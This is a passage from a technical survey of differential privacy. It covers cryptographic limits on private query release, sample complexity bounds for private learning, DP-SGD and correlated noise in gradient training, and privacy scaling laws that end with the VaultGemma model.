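In 2009, Cynthia Dwork, Moni Naor, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some sets of queries no such mechanism exists. Their argument uses traitor tracing, a tool for protecting pay television. A broadcaster gives each of n subscribers a different secret key, and every key decrypts the broadcast. If some subscribers use their keys to build a pirate decoder, the broadcaster can send it test messages and identify at least one of those subscribers. Unless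 the pirates can break the encryption, the broadcaster almost never accuses a subscriber whose key they did not have.

Now treat the keys as the patients' records. For each encrypted bit c, one query asks what fraction of the keys in the dataset decrypt c to 1. For an ordinary broadcast, all keys give the same result, so the true answer is 0 or 1. Anyone with a release that is accurate to within, say, 10% can decrypt the broadcast by rounding the answer. An accurate release is therefore a pirate decoder, and the broadcaster can trace it:

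1. The broadcaster prepares test messages c₀, c₁, …, c_n. The first i subscribers decrypt c_i to 1, and the others decrypt it to 0.
2. The rounded answer is 0 on c₀ and 1 on c_n. Somewhere in between, the probability of a 1 must therefore rise by at least about 1/n from one message to the next, say from c_(i−1) to c_i.
3. Only subscriber i's key decrypts these two messages differently. Without that key, no efficient algorithm can tell them apart, so the broadcaster accuses subscriber i.
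4. Replace subscriber i's key in the dataset with an unused one. Differential privacy requires the accusation to remain almost as likely as before. But subscriber i is now innocent, and a secure scheme almost never accuses an innocent subscriber.

So an efficient release cannot be both accurate and differentially private. This does not rule out the small-database method or multiplicative weights, because they take time exponential in the length of a key, which is long enough to try every key and break the encryption.

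This argument needs an enormous number of queries, one for every possible encrypted message. In 2013, Jonathan Ullman proved a similar result for only about n² queries. His proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, which is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography. It combines encryption with the fingerprinting codes described earlier. A code for n people needs about n² positions, so writing a full codeword into each record would make the records very long. Ullman instead gives each person a short key and puts the codewords into the queries, encrypted so that each person's key unlocks only that person's bits. An efficient mechanism can read only the bits of people in the dataset, so accurate answers let the tracing algorithm identify one of them.

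Under approximate privacy, adding independent Gaussian noise to each answer is an efficient way to answer close to n² queries. For the hospital network's million queries, the largest error at δ = 10^(−9) is about 3%. An efficient mechanism for arbitrary queries therefore cannot answer many more queries than Gaussian noise can, while a mechanism with unlimited time can answer exponentially many.

Synthetic data can be hard to produce even when the answers are easy to publish. Ullman and Vadhan showed in 2011 that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient private mechanism can produce synthetic data that preserves the counts for all pairs of attributes. With d attributes there are only about d² such counts, so a curator can add noise to each one and publish the list.

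Some large sets of queries have enough structure to be answered efficiently. Blum and colleagues give a method for interval queries, such as the number of patients whose income lies between two values. It uses a binary search with noisy counts to divide the income scale into segments that each hold about the same small share of patients, then publishes a synthetic dataset with that share in each segment. If incomes can take 2^d values, this answers about 2^(2d) queries in time polynomial in d.

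The hardness results concern worst-case data and queries. Hardt and colleagues also wrote a version of MWEM that stores the synthetic dataset as a product of smaller tables where possible. It ran in acceptable time on real data with 2^77 possible records and on simple artificial data with 2^1000 possible records. Nikolov noted in 2022 that no known efficient mechanism achieved the best possible error for a given number of records when answering counts over combinations of three attributes.

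## How many more examples does a private learner need?

A curator can also publish a rule that predicts something about new people, such as which patients will react badly to a drug. The standard theory of this task is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives examples from n people sampled at random from an unknown population. Each example consists of one person's attributes and a label, 1 or 0. One rule in a known class H labels everyone correctly, but the learner doesn't know which. The learner outputs a rule, whose error is the share of the population it labels incorrectly. The error must be at most α with probability at least 1 − β, whatever the population and whichever rule in H is correct.

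Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, added the requirement that the learner be differentially private. Each example is one record, and two datasets are neighbours if replacing one example turns one into the other, so the guarantee covers an example's attributes as well as its label. The learner must be private on every possible dataset, although it only has to be accurate on random samples. The guarantee does not cover new people the learned rule is later applied to, as *Characterizing the Sample Complexity of Private Learners* (2014) points out.

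### Learning about a rare case

Suppose slightly more than 1% of patients carry a genetic variant, and H contains two rules, "nobody reacts badly" and "carriers react badly". Only the carriers' labels show which rule is correct. The wrong rule has an error just above 1%, so a learner with α = 1% has to get the carriers right. A sample of n patients contains about αn carriers, and changing their labels turns a dataset that fits one rule into a dataset that fits the other. Group privacy prevents the learner from reliably telling these datasets apart unless αn is at least of order 1/ε, so n must be at least of order 1/(αε).

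An inequality from Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation*, gives exact numbers. Suppose the sample contains k carriers. The learner can fail by giving them the label 1 when 0 is correct, or 0 when 1 is correct. As in the two-dataset proof for counts, group privacy forces the probabilities of these two failures to add up to at least e^(−kε). If each patient is a carrier with probability p, averaging over k gives

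sum of the two failure probabilities ≥ (1 − p·(1 − e^(−ε)))^n.

Without privacy, the right side becomes (1 − p)^n, the probability that the sample contains no carriers. At ε = 0.1, the factor 1 − e^(−ε) is about 9.5%, so privacy has the same effect on this bound as randomly discarding nine in ten carriers. At α = 1% and ε = 0.1, a learner that may fail at most 10% of the time needs about 1,690 examples, compared with 160 without privacy. The formulas 1/(αε) = 1,000 and 1/α = 100 omit a factor of about 1.6 that depends on β.

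As with a single count, allowing a small δ barely lowers this bound. Dharangutte and Sanyal (2026), in *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning*, prove that n must exceed 1/(288αε) whenever δ ≤ ε and H contains two rules that agree on one case and disagree on another. The constant is loose, since the bound requires only 4 examples here.

### Choosing from a finite list of rules

For any finite class, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues use the exponential mechanism. It publishes a rule h from H with probability proportional to

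exp(−ε · mistakes(h) / 2),

where mistakes(h) is the number of training examples that h labels wrongly, which one person's example can change by at most 1.

When one rule in H is always correct, a short calculation shows how many examples are enough. The correct rule makes no mistakes and has weight 1, so the mechanism picks a rule with K mistakes with probability at most e^(−εK/2). A rule whose error exceeds α gets each example wrong with probability above α. Averaging over the random sample and adding up over all the rules in H gives

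Pr[error above α] ≤ |H| · (1 − α·(1 − e^(−ε/2)))^n.

This has the same form as the lower bound, with ε/2 in place of ε. For ε up to 1, it is enough to have n of order

(ln|H| + ln(1/β)) / (αε).

With a million rules, α = 1%, ε = 0.1 and β = 10%, about 33,000 examples are enough for a private learner. A non-private learner that picks any rule that makes no mistakes on its examples needs about 1,600.

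Because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of |H|, it stays moderate for many large classes. With d yes/no attributes, there are 3^d rules of the form "smokers over sixty without diabetes", so ln|H| is proportional to d. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues conclude that almost anything learnable with a polynomial number of examples can also be learned privately with a polynomial number, though the mechanism may take exponential time.

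They also found that a trusted curator greatly reduces the number of examples needed to learn a parity rule, which labels a patient 1 if an odd number of certain attributes are present. With a curator, an efficient private learner needs about 1/ε times as many examples as a non-private one. If patients instead randomise their own records before sending them, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

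### Points and thresholds

Without privacy, the number of examples needed is roughly the VC dimension of H divided by α, even for many infinite classes, and does not depend on ln|H|. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the rules in H can label in every possible way. Private learners can need far more examples, as two classes with VC dimension 1 show.

A point function labels a single value c out of N as 1 and all others as 0. A non-private learner can read c off any example labelled 1. Suppose instead that a purely private learner must output a point function. For each c, there is a dataset in which the same m patients have the value c and the label 1. Only the point function for c labels them correctly, so the packing theorem gives N ≤ 2·e^(mε). The learner therefore needs on the order of log N/(αε) examples.

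Under approximate privacy, the number of examples needed no longer depends on N. The learner counts the examples labelled 1, adds Laplace noise, and publishes their common value if the noisy count exceeds a threshold of order log(1/δ)/ε, so it almost never publishes a value that occurs in only one record.

A purely private learner can also avoid the log N by publishing a rule that is not a point function. Before seeing the data, it draws 22 random rules, each of which labels each value 1 independently with probability 1/8. A rule labels c correctly with probability 1/8, and when it does, it mislabels at most 1/8 of the population on average, and so less than 1/4 at least half the time. Each rule therefore has an error below 1/4 with probability at least 1/16, and the probability that at least one of the 22 has such an error is above 75%. The exponential mechanism then only has to choose from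 22 rules, however large N is.

Amos Beimel, Kobbi Nissim and Uri Stemmer generalised this idea. They considered random lists of rules that, for every correct rule and every population, have probability at least 3/4 of containing a rule with error at most 1/4. The representation dimension of a class is the logarithm of the size of the smallest such list. For fixed α, β and ε, it determines the sample complexity of pure private learning up to a constant factor.

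A threshold rule labels every value from 1 up to some t as 1, and every larger value as 0. For example, the values might be doses and t the largest dose patients tolerate. The table shows how the number of examples needed grows, with all other parameters fixed, for thresholds, point functions, and lines on a p × p grid with arithmetic modulo p.

| Class | No privacy | Approximate privacy | Pure privacy |
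|---|---|---|---|
| Point functions on N values | constant | constant | constant |
| Thresholds on N values | constant | about log* N | log N |
| Lines on a p × p grid | constant | constant | log p |

The iterated logarithm, log* N, is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm before the result falls below 2. It is 4 for N = 65,536 and 5 for N = 2^65536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. For 64-bit numbers, log* N is 4 while the natural logarithm is 44, so learning thresholds with approximate privacy takes few extra examples at any realistic scale.

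Still, log* N has no upper limit. *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* proves that the number of examples must grow with log* N even under approximate privacy. The proof uses a simpler problem: given n numbers between 1 and N, publish any number between the smallest and the largest. A threshold learner can solve this problem if the lower half of the numbers is labeled 1 and the upper half 0, because an accurate threshold then falls within their range.

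1. Suppose a private mechanism succeeds with probability at least 2/3. Sort each dataset's records. They leave n − 1 gaps between them, and the published number falls in the likeliest gap with probability at least 2/(3n).
2. By Ramsey's theorem, every sufficiently large structure contains a large regular part. If N exceeds a tower of exponentials of height about n, there is a large set of values from which every dataset of n records has the same likeliest gap, say the k-th.
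3. Move the two records on either side of the k-th gap along this set, so that the gap takes 3n different, non-overlapping positions. All the resulting datasets differ from one common dataset in two records.
4. By group privacy, on the common dataset the published number falls in each of the 3n positions with probability above 1/(3n). These probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

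N must therefore be smaller than the tower, so n is at least of order log* N. No finite number of examples is enough for thresholds on all whole numbers or on the real line, although a non-private learner needs only a constant number. This proof covers learners that publish a threshold, and later work extended the bound to learners that may publish any rule.

If a private learner also has some public examples without labels, the VC dimension alone determines whether a class is learnable, as it does without privacy. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) describes this setting, called semi-private learning. The learner uses the public examples to reduce H to a finite list of representative rules, then applies the exponential mechanism to the private examples to choose a rule from the list.

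### The link to online learning

In online learning, an adversary chooses cases one at a time. The learner predicts each label and then sees the correct one. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the number of mistakes the adversary can force even on the best learner while keeping the labels consistent with some rule in the class. For thresholds on 1,023 values, it is 10, because the adversary can repeatedly pick the middle value, declare the prediction wrong and continue in the half that remains possible. For thresholds on infinitely many values, the adversary can force mistakes forever. For point functions, the dimension is 1.

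Under approximate privacy, a class is learnable if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. Noga Alon, Roi Livni, Maryanthe Malliaris and Shay Moran proved in 2019 that finite dimension is necessary. A class with Littlestone dimension D contains thresholds on about log D points, so learning it privately takes at least order log* D examples. Mark Bun, Livni and Moran proved in 2020 that finite dimension is also sufficient. They used an online learner to build an algorithm that often outputs the same rule on different samples, which lets it publish that rule privately. The classes that can be learned privately from random examples are therefore the same ones that can be learned non-privately from adversarial examples.

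The 2020 proof needs a number of examples doubly exponential in D. Later papers reduced this to about D^6 and then D^5. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, October 2026) reduced it to order D·log D for fixed accuracy and privacy parameters. Its method modifies the exponential mechanism so that the list of candidate rules can depend on the data.

Linear subspaces of dimension at most d are an example. Each rule labels a vector 1 if it lies in a given subspace, and the candidates are the subspaces spanned by some of the positive examples. Deleting one example can remove a candidate V from the list, which could reveal that the example was there. But the list then still includes a subspace W of V that has one dimension less and contains all of V's other examples. The mechanism favors candidates with fewer dimensions, by enough per dimension that the weight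 of V is at most δ/8 times that of W. Each W corresponds to at most one such V, so the candidates that disappear have a total probability of at most δ/8, which the definition of approximate privacy allows.

The resulting learner needs on the order of d·log(1/(αεδ))/(αε) examples when β is fixed. For a general class, Moran and Yan use ideas from model theory, a branch of logic, to build a substitute for the number of missing dimensions.

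### Equal dimensions, different costs

The VC and Littlestone dimensions together do not determine how many examples a private learner needs. Dharangutte and Sanyal prove this with two classes that both have VC dimension v and Littlestone dimension D. A rule in the product class sets an independent threshold on each of v separate scales. A rule in the union class either labels v points arbitrarily or sets a single threshold on one long scale. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the product class needs v·log*(D/v) examples and the union class needs v + log* D. If v is about log* D, the product class needs roughly v² examples and the union class roughly v.

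The product class needs more examples because the numbers required for its thresholds add up. To prove this, Dharangutte and Sanyal combine v datasets that are each hard for a private threshold learner. Restricting a private learner for the combined dataset to one scale gives a private learner for that scale's threshold. If the scale has too few examples, this learner mislabels a constant fraction of them on average. If the combined dataset is too small, this happens on every scale, and the combined learner makes too many mistakes in total.

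The same argument applies to any class that contains several independent learning problems. For example, a box in d dimensions has a separate threshold along each axis. The table gives the resulting bounds, omitting a common factor of 1/(αε) and all logarithmic factors except log(1/δ).

| Rules | Earlier lower bound | New lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes in d dimensions, N values per axis | d + log* N | d · log* N | d · log* N |
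| Unions of k intervals on N points | k + log* N | k · log*(N/k) | k · log* N |
| Linear subspaces of dimension up to d | d | d · log(1/δ) | d · log(1/δ) |
| Half-spaces in d dimensions, N values per axis | d + log* N | d · log* N | d^2.5 · log* N |

Rectangles are boxes with d = 2. The bound for subspaces holds over number systems with at least about 1/δ elements, so Moran and Yan's learner is optimal there. A gap remains for half-spaces.

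Several researchers had conjectured an upper bound polynomial in the VC dimension and in log* of the Littlestone dimension, and these results did not rule it out. In November 2026, Stemmer and Tsfadia disproved the conjecture in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*. For every L ≥ 4, they constructed a class with VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension L for which a private learner needs order L·log L examples. Moran and Yan's general bound is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, even for classes that are very easy to learn without privacy.

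The construction draws its examples from a hidden chain of m = L − 2 nested sets of words, with F₁ inside F₂ and so on up to F_m. Each example shows one set from the chain, chosen at random. The proof starts with the task of naming any word in F_m.

1. Without privacy, one example is enough, because every set in the chain lies inside F_m.
2. Blank out all the examples that show one particular set, F_j. Even someone who knows the rest of the chain faces (m + 1)^4 equally likely candidates for F_j, and no two of them add the same new word. The chance of naming a word that F_j adds is therefore at most 1/(m + 1)^4.
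3. Restoring the blanked examples changes about n/m records. At ε = 1 and with a small enough delta, this can multiply the chance by at most about e^(1.7n/m).
4. An algorithm that names a word in F_m at least half the time must, for some j, name a word that F_j adds with probability at least 1/(2m). This requires e^(1.7n/m) to be at least of order m³, so n must be at least of order m·log m.

To turn this into a learning problem, Stemmer and Tsfadia assign a line to each set and label each point by whether it lies on that line. Any two positive examples determine the label of a suitable third point, which keeps the VC dimension at 2. An accurate prediction rule reveals enough about the chain to identify a word in F_m.

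### When sampling error hides the cost

So far, some rule in H has labelled every case correctly. If no rule does, the goal is an error within α of the best rule's, which is called agnostic learning. Estimating a rule's error from n examples involves a sampling error of order 1/√n, so even a non-private learner needs order 1/α² examples. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues show that the exponential mechanism succeeds with

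n = 6 · (ln|H| + ln(1/β)) · max{1/(αε), 1/α²}.

At α = 1% and ε = 0.1, the privacy term is 1,000 and the sampling term is 10,000, so privacy doesn't change the order of the sample size. It would do so only if ε were smaller than α. When a rule in H is always correct, the sampling term is 1/α instead of 1/α², and the privacy term is 1/ε times the sampling term.

The two terms can also depend on different properties of the class. In Moran and Yan's bound for agnostic learning under approximate privacy, the sampling term is proportional to the VC dimension, while the privacy term depends on the Littlestone dimension. For Stemmer and Tsfadia's class with L = 100, ignoring constants and other logarithms, the sampling term at α = 1% is about 20,000 and the privacy term at ε = 0.1 is about 460,000, roughly 23 times larger.

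Estimating the shares of k categories in a population involves the same two terms. Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, study the case where each person contributes m records and the guarantee covers all of them. They measure the error α as half the sum of the absolute errors in the k shares. Up to logarithmic factors, pure privacy requires

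k/(α²m) + k/(αε√m) + k/ε

people. The first term is the sampling cost, and the other two come from privacy. The table gives the terms for 50 categories at α = 5% and ε = 0.1.

| Records per person | k/(α²m) | k/(αε√m) | k/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 500 |

Sampling error accounts for more of the data a private learner needs when each person contributes one record, but privacy accounts for more when each contributes a hundred, because extra records from the same person reduce sampling error faster than they reduce the noise needed to hide that person. In *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains*, Gupta, Guzmán and Ullah (2026) also find separate terms in 1/α² and 1/(αε) when they protect single observations in sequences where each state depends only on the one before.

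Li and colleagues compare two tasks, identification and generation, that idealise what language models do. In both, the learner has a list of languages, each a set of strings, and receives n random strings from an unknown source. In identification, it chooses a language that contains nearly as large a share of the source's strings as any on the list. In generation, it produces a new string that the source could also produce.

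For identification, privacy adds a negligible chance of error at any fixed ε once n is large enough. The learner must compare shares to within some precision η. Ignoring factors for the number of languages compared, the probability of a wrong choice is about e^(−nη²/8) from sampling error and about e^(−εnη/4) from privacy noise. At η = 5%, ε = 0.1 and n = 20,000, these probabilities are about 0.2% and one in 70 billion.

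Generation depends on which strings are missing from the sample. A string that the source produces with probability p is missing with probability about e^(−np), and changing about np records could also remove it. The sampling error and the privacy error therefore both fall exponentially in np, so privacy can noticeably increase the number of strings needed. For some pairs of languages, pure privacy at ε = 0.1 requires about ten times as many strings as non-private generation for the same reliability, up to a constant factor.

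This assumes the learner knows in advance how many strings, taken in a fixed order, it must check to rule out every language containing strings the source never produces. Without that knowledge, pure privacy can prevent the error from falling exponentially in n at all, because an output that is likely when a very rare string is possible must remain almost as likely when that string is impossible. For the pairs of languages where this happens, approximate privacy restores the exponential rate if and only if log(1/δ) grows more slowly than n.

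## What does a privacy budget cost when a model is trained by gradient descent?

Engineers today usually train a model by starting with arbitrary parameter values rather than choosing from a list of candidate rules. They adjust the values over many steps to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model fits the training examples. In gradient descent, each step moves the parameters against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The gradient is an average over records and has one entry per parameter, so a private version has to release thousands of noisy averages, each with perhaps millions of entries, under a single privacy budget.

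### The smallest excess loss

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing p parameters to minimise the average loss over n records. The excess loss is the gap between the average loss achieved and the smallest possible one. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) determined how small a private algorithm can keep this gap. They assume that each record's loss is convex (shaped like a bowl), that its gradient has a norm (length) of at most 1, and that the parameters lie in a set of diameter 1. A strongly convex loss curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. The table gives the lower bounds without constants.

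| Loss | Pure privacy | Approximate privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | p/(εn) | √p/(εn) |
| Strongly convex | p²/(εn)² | p/(εn)² |

With 1,000 parameters, 100,000 records and ε = 1, the bounds for convex losses are 0.01 under pure privacy and about 0.0003 under approximate privacy. Doubling either ε or the number of records halves both bounds.

These bounds follow from the ones for averages. Suppose each record d is a vector of p entries, each ±1/√p, so that d has length 1. Let θ be the parameter vector, with length at most 1, and let the loss on d be −θ·d.

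1. The average loss is −θ·v, where v is the average record. The best θ is the vector u of length 1 that points in the same direction as v.
2. Any other θ has an excess loss of at least ½·‖v‖·‖θ − u‖².
3. Choose datasets in which all but about p/ε of the records cancel in pairs. Then ‖v‖ is about p/(εn), and the analyst knows this length beforehand.
4. If a private θ were always close to u, multiplying it by p/(εn) would give a private estimate of v with an error well below p/(εn). The packing theorem rules this out.
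5. On some dataset, θ therefore misses u by at least a constant distance, and its excess loss is of order p/(εn).

For approximate privacy, the proof uses fingerprinting instead of packing, which replaces p with √p in the bound. For strongly convex losses, the proof takes the loss to be half the squared distance between θ and d. The average v minimizes this loss over the dataset, so the excess loss of a private θ is half its squared error as an estimate of v.

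Known algorithms match the bounds up to logarithmic factors. A version of the exponential mechanism does so under pure privacy. Noisy gradient descent does so under approximate privacy, using one random record per step and n² steps for n records (10 billion steps for 100,000 records). Advanced composition allows that many steps within the privacy budget. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta knew of no way to make gradient descent optimal under pure privacy.

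### Loss on new people

A model's users care about its loss on new cases, which includes sampling error. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, showed that the best excess loss on the population under approximate privacy is of order

1/√n + √p/(εn),

ignoring the delta factor. Non-private training has the same 1/√n term. At a fixed epsilon, privacy therefore doesn't change the rate as long as p is at most of order n. The delta factor lowers this threshold somewhat. With a million records, ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−12), the two terms in their explicit bound are equal at about 36,000 parameters. At ε = 0.1, they are equal at about 360.

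Their algorithm needs a lot of computation. With a million records, ε = 1, the same delta and a model of up to about 9,000 parameters, it takes 125,000 steps with about 1,400 records each, or 177 passes over the data. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) achieved the same optimal loss with order n gradient computations, the same order as non-private training.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so none of these theorems applies to them directly. In practice, engineers train them with a noisy form of gradient descent and measure the resulting loss.

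### DP-SGD step by step

The standard algorithm is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Martín Abadi and colleagues gave it its usual form in 2016. It repeats the first four of these operations T times:

1. Sample: each record enters the current batch independently with probability q = B/n, so the batch has about B records.
2. Clip: the algorithm computes each record's gradient g separately and multiplies it by min(1, ζ/‖g‖). No record then contributes a vector longer than ζ, the clipping norm.
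3. Add noise: it sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σζ to each entry, and divides by B. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
4. Update: an ordinary optimiser moves the parameters using this noisy average. This is post-processing and uses no budget.
5. Account: a program adds up the privacy losses of all T steps and reports the total epsilon for a chosen delta.

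Clipping is necessary because a single record's gradient could otherwise be arbitrarily large. It also distorts the average because it shortens the gradients of unusual examples most. This is one way privacy can affect small groups more than large ones.

Random sampling reduces the privacy loss of each step. Suppose a step would be ε₀-differentially private if it used every record. With sampling, Alice's record takes part with probability q. If P₀ is the probability of some output without her and P₁ the probability with her, then the output now has probability (1 − q)·P₀ + q·P₁. Since P₁ is at most e^(ε₀)·P₀, her record raises the probability by a factor of at most

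1 + q·(e^(ε₀) − 1).

At ε₀ = 1 and q = 0.001, this gives an epsilon of about 0.0017. Accounting programs use a tighter version of the argument for Gaussian noise. The argument fails if an attacker knows which records were in each batch.

### The noise in one step

If the clipping norm and the noise multiplier are both 1, each entry of the averaged gradient gets noise with standard deviation 1/B, where B is the batch size. For a model with p parameters, the whole noise vector has a norm of about √p/B. The average of the clipped gradients has a norm of at most 1, and usually less because the gradients of different records partly cancel.

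| Batch size | Noise norm, one million parameters | Noise norm, one billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

Training can still work when the noise is as large as the gradient, because the noise points in a random direction. With a million parameters and a batch of 1,000, the noise has norm 1, but its component along any one direction, including the gradient's, is about 0.001. If the loss depends on only a few directions, most of the noise moves the parameters without changing the loss.

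Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, turned this idea into a theorem. For each k, let G_k be the largest part of the gradient that can lie outside a suitable k-dimensional subspace. If the gradients lie entirely in r dimensions, √r replaces √p in the excess loss. If G_k falls at least as fast as k^(−c) for some c above 1/2, the excess loss is of order

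(√(ln(1/δ)) / (εn))^(2c/(1+2c)),

which does not contain p. For 100,000 records, ε = 1, δ = 10^(−6) and c = 1, this is about 0.001, ignoring constants. The worst-case rate for a model with 100 million parameters is 0.37.

The theorem requires a convex loss and parameters that can take any value. If the parameters are confined to a bounded set, the earlier lower bound still holds, even though the average gradient in its proof always points the same way. The irrelevant noise pushes the parameters out of the set, and moving them back also shrinks their useful part. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned large language models privately, they found that most of the gradient lay in a few directions. This is a plausible explanation for the good results of private fine-tuning, but the theorem does not prove it, because the models' losses are not convex.

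### Planning a budget

At a fixed noise multiplier, doubling the batch size halves the noise but also doubles the computation per step. At a fixed total epsilon, the benefit eventually stops. The algorithm of Bassily, Feldman and colleagues adds noise with standard deviation

√(8T·ln(1/δ)) / (εn)

to each entry of the averaged gradient. The batch size does not appear in this formula, but the formula is valid only for batches of at least n·√(ε/(4T)) records. Above that size, a larger batch dilutes the noise but makes each record equally more likely to take part, and the two effects cancel.

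Suppose there are a million records, 10,000 steps, ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−12). The threshold is 5,000 records, and the noise on each entry is about 0.0015. For a batch of 5 records, the formula gives a noise multiplier of 0.007. That little noise would expose anyone in the batch, so a small batch needs more noise than the formula gives.

More data also reduces the noise, but only if the batches grow too. With 100 million records and a correspondingly smaller delta, the formula gives nearly a hundred times less noise. The threshold batch size rises to 500,000, so each step takes a hundred times as much computation. Taking fewer steps reduces both the computation and the noise, which grows as √T, but gives the model less time to learn.

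Reducing the number of parameters shortens the noise vector and makes each gradient faster to compute, but a smaller model can represent less. An engineer can also keep the model large and train only some of its parameters, or project the gradients onto a subspace. *Privately Learning Subspaces* (2021) gives private algorithms for finding such a subspace. Running them on the sensitive records uses part of the privacy budget.

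Trial runs also use the privacy budget. Engineers normally train a model many times to find a good learning rate or batch size. Each run on the private data counts, even if nobody publishes the resulting model, because the final choice of settings depends on it. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta analyse a simple procedure that gives each of k runs a share ε/k of the budget and then selects the best result with the exponential mechanism. With ten runs, each run needs about ten times as much noise, or roughly three times as much with advanced composition, and the total computation is ten times greater. Finding the settings on public data or predicting them from smaller experiments reduces this overhead. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) is about carrying settings over from one training run to another.

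### Noise that cancels

With a fixed step size, the parameters after t steps equal their starting values minus the step size times the sum of the first t noisy gradients. The error in these running sums therefore matters more than the error in any one gradient. This is the running-count problem again, with vectors instead of counts. Independent noise is a poor choice for this problem, so DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) and related methods correlate the noise across steps, and later noise cancels part of the earlier noise.

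For example, suppose each step adds fresh noise and subtracts 95% of the previous step's fresh noise, so that only 5% of each older noise term remains in the running sum. An attacker who sees every step can partly undo the cancellation, so the noise has to be larger. If each record is used in only one step, the noise must be 3.2 times as large, by the formula in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025). After 1,000 steps, the error in the running sum has a standard deviation of 6.0, compared with 31.6 for independent noise of standard deviation 1 per step.

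Correlated noise loses its advantage over independent noise if every record takes part in every step. The same scheme then needs noise about 20 times as large as independent noise, while the cancellation reduces the final error only 17-fold. Pillutla and colleagues show that no pattern of correlation improves on independent noise in this case. The gains are largest when training passes over the data once, and they remain substantial in large training runs with limited computation.

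Correlated noise also helps when the curator cannot choose batches at random. DP-SGD then loses the privacy gain from sampling, and *Gradient Descent with Linearly Correlated Noise* (2023) notes that DP-FTRL gives better guarantees. When random sampling is possible and the gain is large, the best mechanism correlates noise over fewer steps. In one comparison with 2,048 steps, sampling made a large difference at ε = 1 but almost none at ε = 10.

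*Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) proved that the improvement from correlating the noise depends on the effective dimension and on the condition number, which measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. Finding and using the best correlation pattern takes extra computation and memory. An unrestricted search becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 training steps, so implementations use simpler patterns that are nearly as good.

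### How large should a private model be?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size, its training data and the computation used. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) derived such laws for private training in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in masked words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. For each size, they tried three learning rates and 18 noise levels, plus training without noise.

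They treated the loss as a function of model size, number of steps and the noise-batch ratio, which is the standard deviation of the noise on each entry of the average gradient. This avoided a separate training run for every combination of epsilon, dataset size and batch size, because an accounting program can calculate the ratio each combination requires. All experiments used real batches of 1,024 records, so the results for larger batches are extrapolations and may understate the benefit of large batches, which also reduce ordinary sampling noise.

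The best private models are much smaller than the best non-private ones. With 10^22 arithmetic operations for training, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion for the best non-private model. Non-private training usually works best with about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. McKenna and colleagues found that private training with epsilon between 1 and 10 typically works well with 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter.

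More computation eventually stops helping. With 100 million people contributing one text each and ε = 1, the loss barely improves beyond about 10^20 operations, at which point the best model has 114 million parameters. Lowering the loss much further requires more people or a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, ε ≈ 10 and 10^23 operations.

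The noise still matters even when epsilon is very large. At ε = 1,000, where the formal guarantee is meaningless, the best ratio of tokens to parameters still behaves more like it does at ε = 1 than like it does without privacy. The error required for a single count would be negligible at a much smaller epsilon, but in training the budget has to cover thousands of steps.

Choosing the wrong configuration wastes much of the budget. With 10^19 operations and 10 million records, a 335-million-parameter model trained in batches of 1,295 performed very poorly at most values of epsilon. That configuration is close to what non-private scaling laws recommend. A well-chosen configuration using a fifth of the computation did about as well as the best of three standard configurations.

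### VaultGemma

Google used these laws to plan VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. At its release in September 2025, it was the largest openly available model trained privately from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^(−10). Training took 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The final loss was within 1% of the loss the laws predicted.

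The noise vector has a norm of about 0.04 times the clipping norm. With batches of 1,000 and the same noise multiplier, it would be about 19 times the clipping norm. By the simple formula for Gaussian noise, a single step on the whole dataset with this multiplier would have an ε of about 12, and 100,000 such steps would have an ε of about 136,000. Sampling makes ε = 2 possible because each of the roughly 12.7 billion sequences in the training data (13 trillion tokens) had only about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering a given batch.

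The run processed about 53,000 tokens per parameter and took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation could have trained a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters. The developers also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make room for large batches.

The table compares the model's scores, in per cent, with those of two non-private models.

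| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
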